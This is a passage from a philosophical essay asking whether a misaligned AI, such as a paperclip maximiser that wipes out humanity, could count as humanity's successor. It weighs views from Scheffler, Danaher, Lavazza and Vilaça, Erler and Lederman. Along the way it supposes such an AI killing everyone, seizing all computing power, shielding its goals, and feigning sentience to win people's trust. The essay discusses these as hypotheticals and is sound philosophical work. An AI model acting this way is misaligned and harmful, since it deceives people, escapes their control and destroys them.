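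An AI that stored every painting, score and theorem would preserve much of what we value. But if it was only a clever wanton, valuing itself would have disappeared from the earth, even if the AI also did physics for ten trillion years. If it instead loved its paperclips, and felt real joy when it made one and grief when one rusted, some valuing would survive. Few people would find this much of a comfort, which suggests we want our successors to value things we could at least recognise as worth valuing.

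One can be pessimistic about a misaligned AI without accepting Scheffler's psychology. Cholbi argues that people who think only experiences have value have just as much reason to hope that humanity lasts. Such people would see nothing good in the research of an AI that had no experiences. They might judge an AI that enjoyed making paperclips more favorably than Shiffrin does, since its enjoyment would be a good experience whatever caused it. But they would value the AI's physics only as a means to that enjoyment.

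### Successors made on purpose

An AI could do much better than this if people designed it to succeed them. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that we have reason to build such beings because they could give us a better collective afterlife than human children can. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who builds a daughter. Danaher thinks we want future generations to have a similar outlook and similar values, and to be willing to preserve and build on our knowledge, art and other traditions. He doesn't think their genes matter to us. Artificial offspring could carry on our traditions without tiring or falling ill. They could also leave the earth before the sun destroys it, without having to take oxygen.

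Danaher reruns Scheffler's first thought experiment to show that such beings could matter to us as much as human successors. In his version, the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and a meteor or a computer virus will wipe them out thirty days after your death. He expects this to cause a similar level of despair.

The same test gives a very different result for a misaligned AI. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser will replace humanity when you die, and that an asteroid will destroy the maximiser thirty days later. Learning about the asteroid would hardly make the news worse. Many people would be relieved that the AI would not have time to reach other inhabited planets, though a physicist might slightly regret that its experiments would go unfinished.

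A misaligned AI that satisfied premise 1 would fail Danaher's main condition, because it would share our projects only as means. It would also fail the condition, which he gives in a footnote, that artificial offspring should not be superintelligent. He wants their abilities to fall within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, because beings drastically different from us might no longer care about our projects. The AI would easily meet his requirement that our successors be hard to destroy, but that is good only if a successor has decent aims, since a maximiser that lasted for ever would never make way for anything better.

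It is harder to say whether the AI would pass Danaher's test for sentience. He thinks we can infer sentience only from behaviour or by analogy with ourselves, and that the possibility of unconscious artificial offspring should trouble us no more than the possibility that all future humans will be unconscious. That conclusion seems hasty, because we know that other people have brains like ours, whereas a machine trained on human writing could describe pain fluently whether or not it felt any. A misaligned AI might behave like a sentient being only while this helped it to convince people.

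Lavazza and Vilaça set a lower standard, requiring only that humanity's heirs be sentient or rational. A paperclip maximiser might qualify even if it felt nothing, if being rational only means choosing means to an end well. They also suggest that a superintelligent AI that took humanity's place could be a "super-successor". People would have created and educated it, so it would incorporate much of what humans had been and done. They admit that it might not be the successor we would like, and compare this succession to the story of Cain, who murdered his brother and went on to have both good and bad descendants.

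A misaligned AI would probably make copies or improved versions of itself, and it would have strong reason to give them the same goal. The comparison with Cain is therefore too generous, because his descendants were new people with aims of their own and could turn out better than he did. If Bostrom is right that agents tend to protect their final goals, we should not expect a paperclip maximiser's successors to take up music, as Cain's descendant Jubal did.

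Erler thinks it unlikely, though not inconceivable, that the kind of AI usually described in risk scenarios would be a satisfactory successor. People would have designed it only as a tool, so there would be little reason for it to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want. They are partly right about its education, because an AI trained on human writing would contain a lot of information about us, but that information alone would not make it a satisfactory successor.

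Lavazza and Vilaça's best hope, suggested by one of their reviewers, is that an AI might destroy humanity by accident without seeking to control all the world's computers. That would leave room for gentler successors that people had prepared in advance. Erler replies that, according to Bostrom, a superintelligence would be highly likely to seek ever more computing power. Our chosen successors would be using some of the computers it sought. They might survive if the misaligned AI had an unusually modest goal, but then human projects would continue in spite of the AI.

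### The last explorers

Scheffler imagines how cancer researchers and historians would feel, while the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes his own feelings. *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, which Lederman wrote about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, asks what would happen to people like him if machines did all intellectual work better than they could. He grew up thinking of discoveries as the grand prizes of life, and his heroes were polar explorers. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912 and found that Roald Amundsen had got there a month earlier. Only one person can be first to see a place, so machines could leave no discoveries for people to make.

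Lederman eventually concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, an understanding of the subject or the solution to a practical problem, rather than because it came first. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved thousands or perhaps millions of lives. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had been any worse. Lederman adds that some truths, for example about mathematics or the nature of our existence, may be good to understand even if a machine found them first.

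He is writing about a benign future in which people live comfortably alongside the machines. Most of his consolations require people, so they would disappear if a misaligned AI displaced humanity. The AI's discoveries would not cure anyone or give any human the pleasure of making them. Of the things he thinks make discovery worthwhile, only understanding might remain, and only if the AI's kind of understanding is good in itself.

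Lederman is still sad after all his arguments. He says he works in a little backwater of human thought and can't follow every detail of what the best researchers do, but he understands enough to feel part of a joint effort to advance knowledge. He expects the work of superintelligent machines would be as alien to him as ours is to a cockroach, so he would lose the feeling of taking part even if the machines were kind.

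We think of modern physicists as continuing Archimedes' work, even though he would be just as lost at one of their conferences. But someone could teach him what he had missed, and plenty of people would probably be eager to. A benign AI might be willing to teach us in the same way, but a misaligned AI would have no reason to.

### An unread proof and a hostile heir

A mathematician might spend twenty years on a proof and die with one step missing. An AI could then supply the step, confirm that the proof is correct, and store it where nobody, including the AI, will ever look at it again.

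Something has gone right in this case, since you wanted a proof of the theorem and now there is one. Scheffler's view that we care about more than our own experiences explains how this could matter to you even though you will never know about it. On Popper's account, the proof is objective knowledge because somebody could read it. But it has led to almost none of the things that Lederman thinks make a discovery worthwhile. The AI that finishes your proof may be much like the sleepwalker in Erler's reply, who might complete a novel that nobody would ever consciously read.

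Most mathematicians would probably still prefer the stored proof to no proof, but a stored proof might be read someday, as Archimedes' *Method* eventually was. Suppose instead that the AI erases your proof a second after completing it. If that seems hardly better than leaving the proof unfinished, you mainly wanted a reader. If it seems just as good as storing the proof, you only wanted somebody to prove the theorem, and a misaligned AI could do that for you.

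That attitude can lead to strange results. Lederman describes how William Shanks calculated pi to 707 digits by hand in 1873 but made a mistake at the 527th, so almost 200 of them were wrong. Bostrom's AI that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi would correct the mistake and continue for as long as it had energy. It would be fully devoted to Shanks's project, but he would presumably still have objected if it had killed his family and used their atoms to build computers.

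In the second case, an AI destroys humanity and extends your physics. It uses your equations to design reactors, finds where the equations fail and replaces them with better ones. Unlike the stored proof, your work leads to new theories, each of which depends on the one before. Your physics has an afterlife if that only requires knowledge to keep growing.

Most people would probably recoil from this, and they could do so because the AI killed everyone or because it doesn't care about physics. To weigh these reasons separately, suppose that infertility ends humanity and alien physicists find your papers a thousand years later. If the papers fascinate them, many of us would find that a real consolation. If they only want your equations for their mining equipment, it would console us much less, even though they have done us no harm. Now suppose that the aliens love physics but killed us to get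 our libraries. You would probably wish that no one had continued your work, even if they did it very well.

A culture may still be entitled to honour someone whom one of its members killed. A Roman soldier killed Archimedes when Syracuse fell in 212 BC. In 75 BC Cicero, then a Roman official in Sicily, searched for Archimedes' tomb and found it overgrown with brambles. Few people would say that Cicero had no right to honour him because of what an earlier Roman had done. But Cicero admired Archimedes and had not killed him, whereas the misaligned AI would itself be the killer and would have no reason to regret what it did unless regret helped it make paperclips.

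Some physicists might care only that their questions are answered correctly, not who answers them or why. Scheffler doesn't claim that everyone shares the attitudes he describes, so he doesn't have to call these physicists irrational. They would have the most to gain from a misaligned AI, but even they would be disappointed when it reached a question it had no practical reason to answer.
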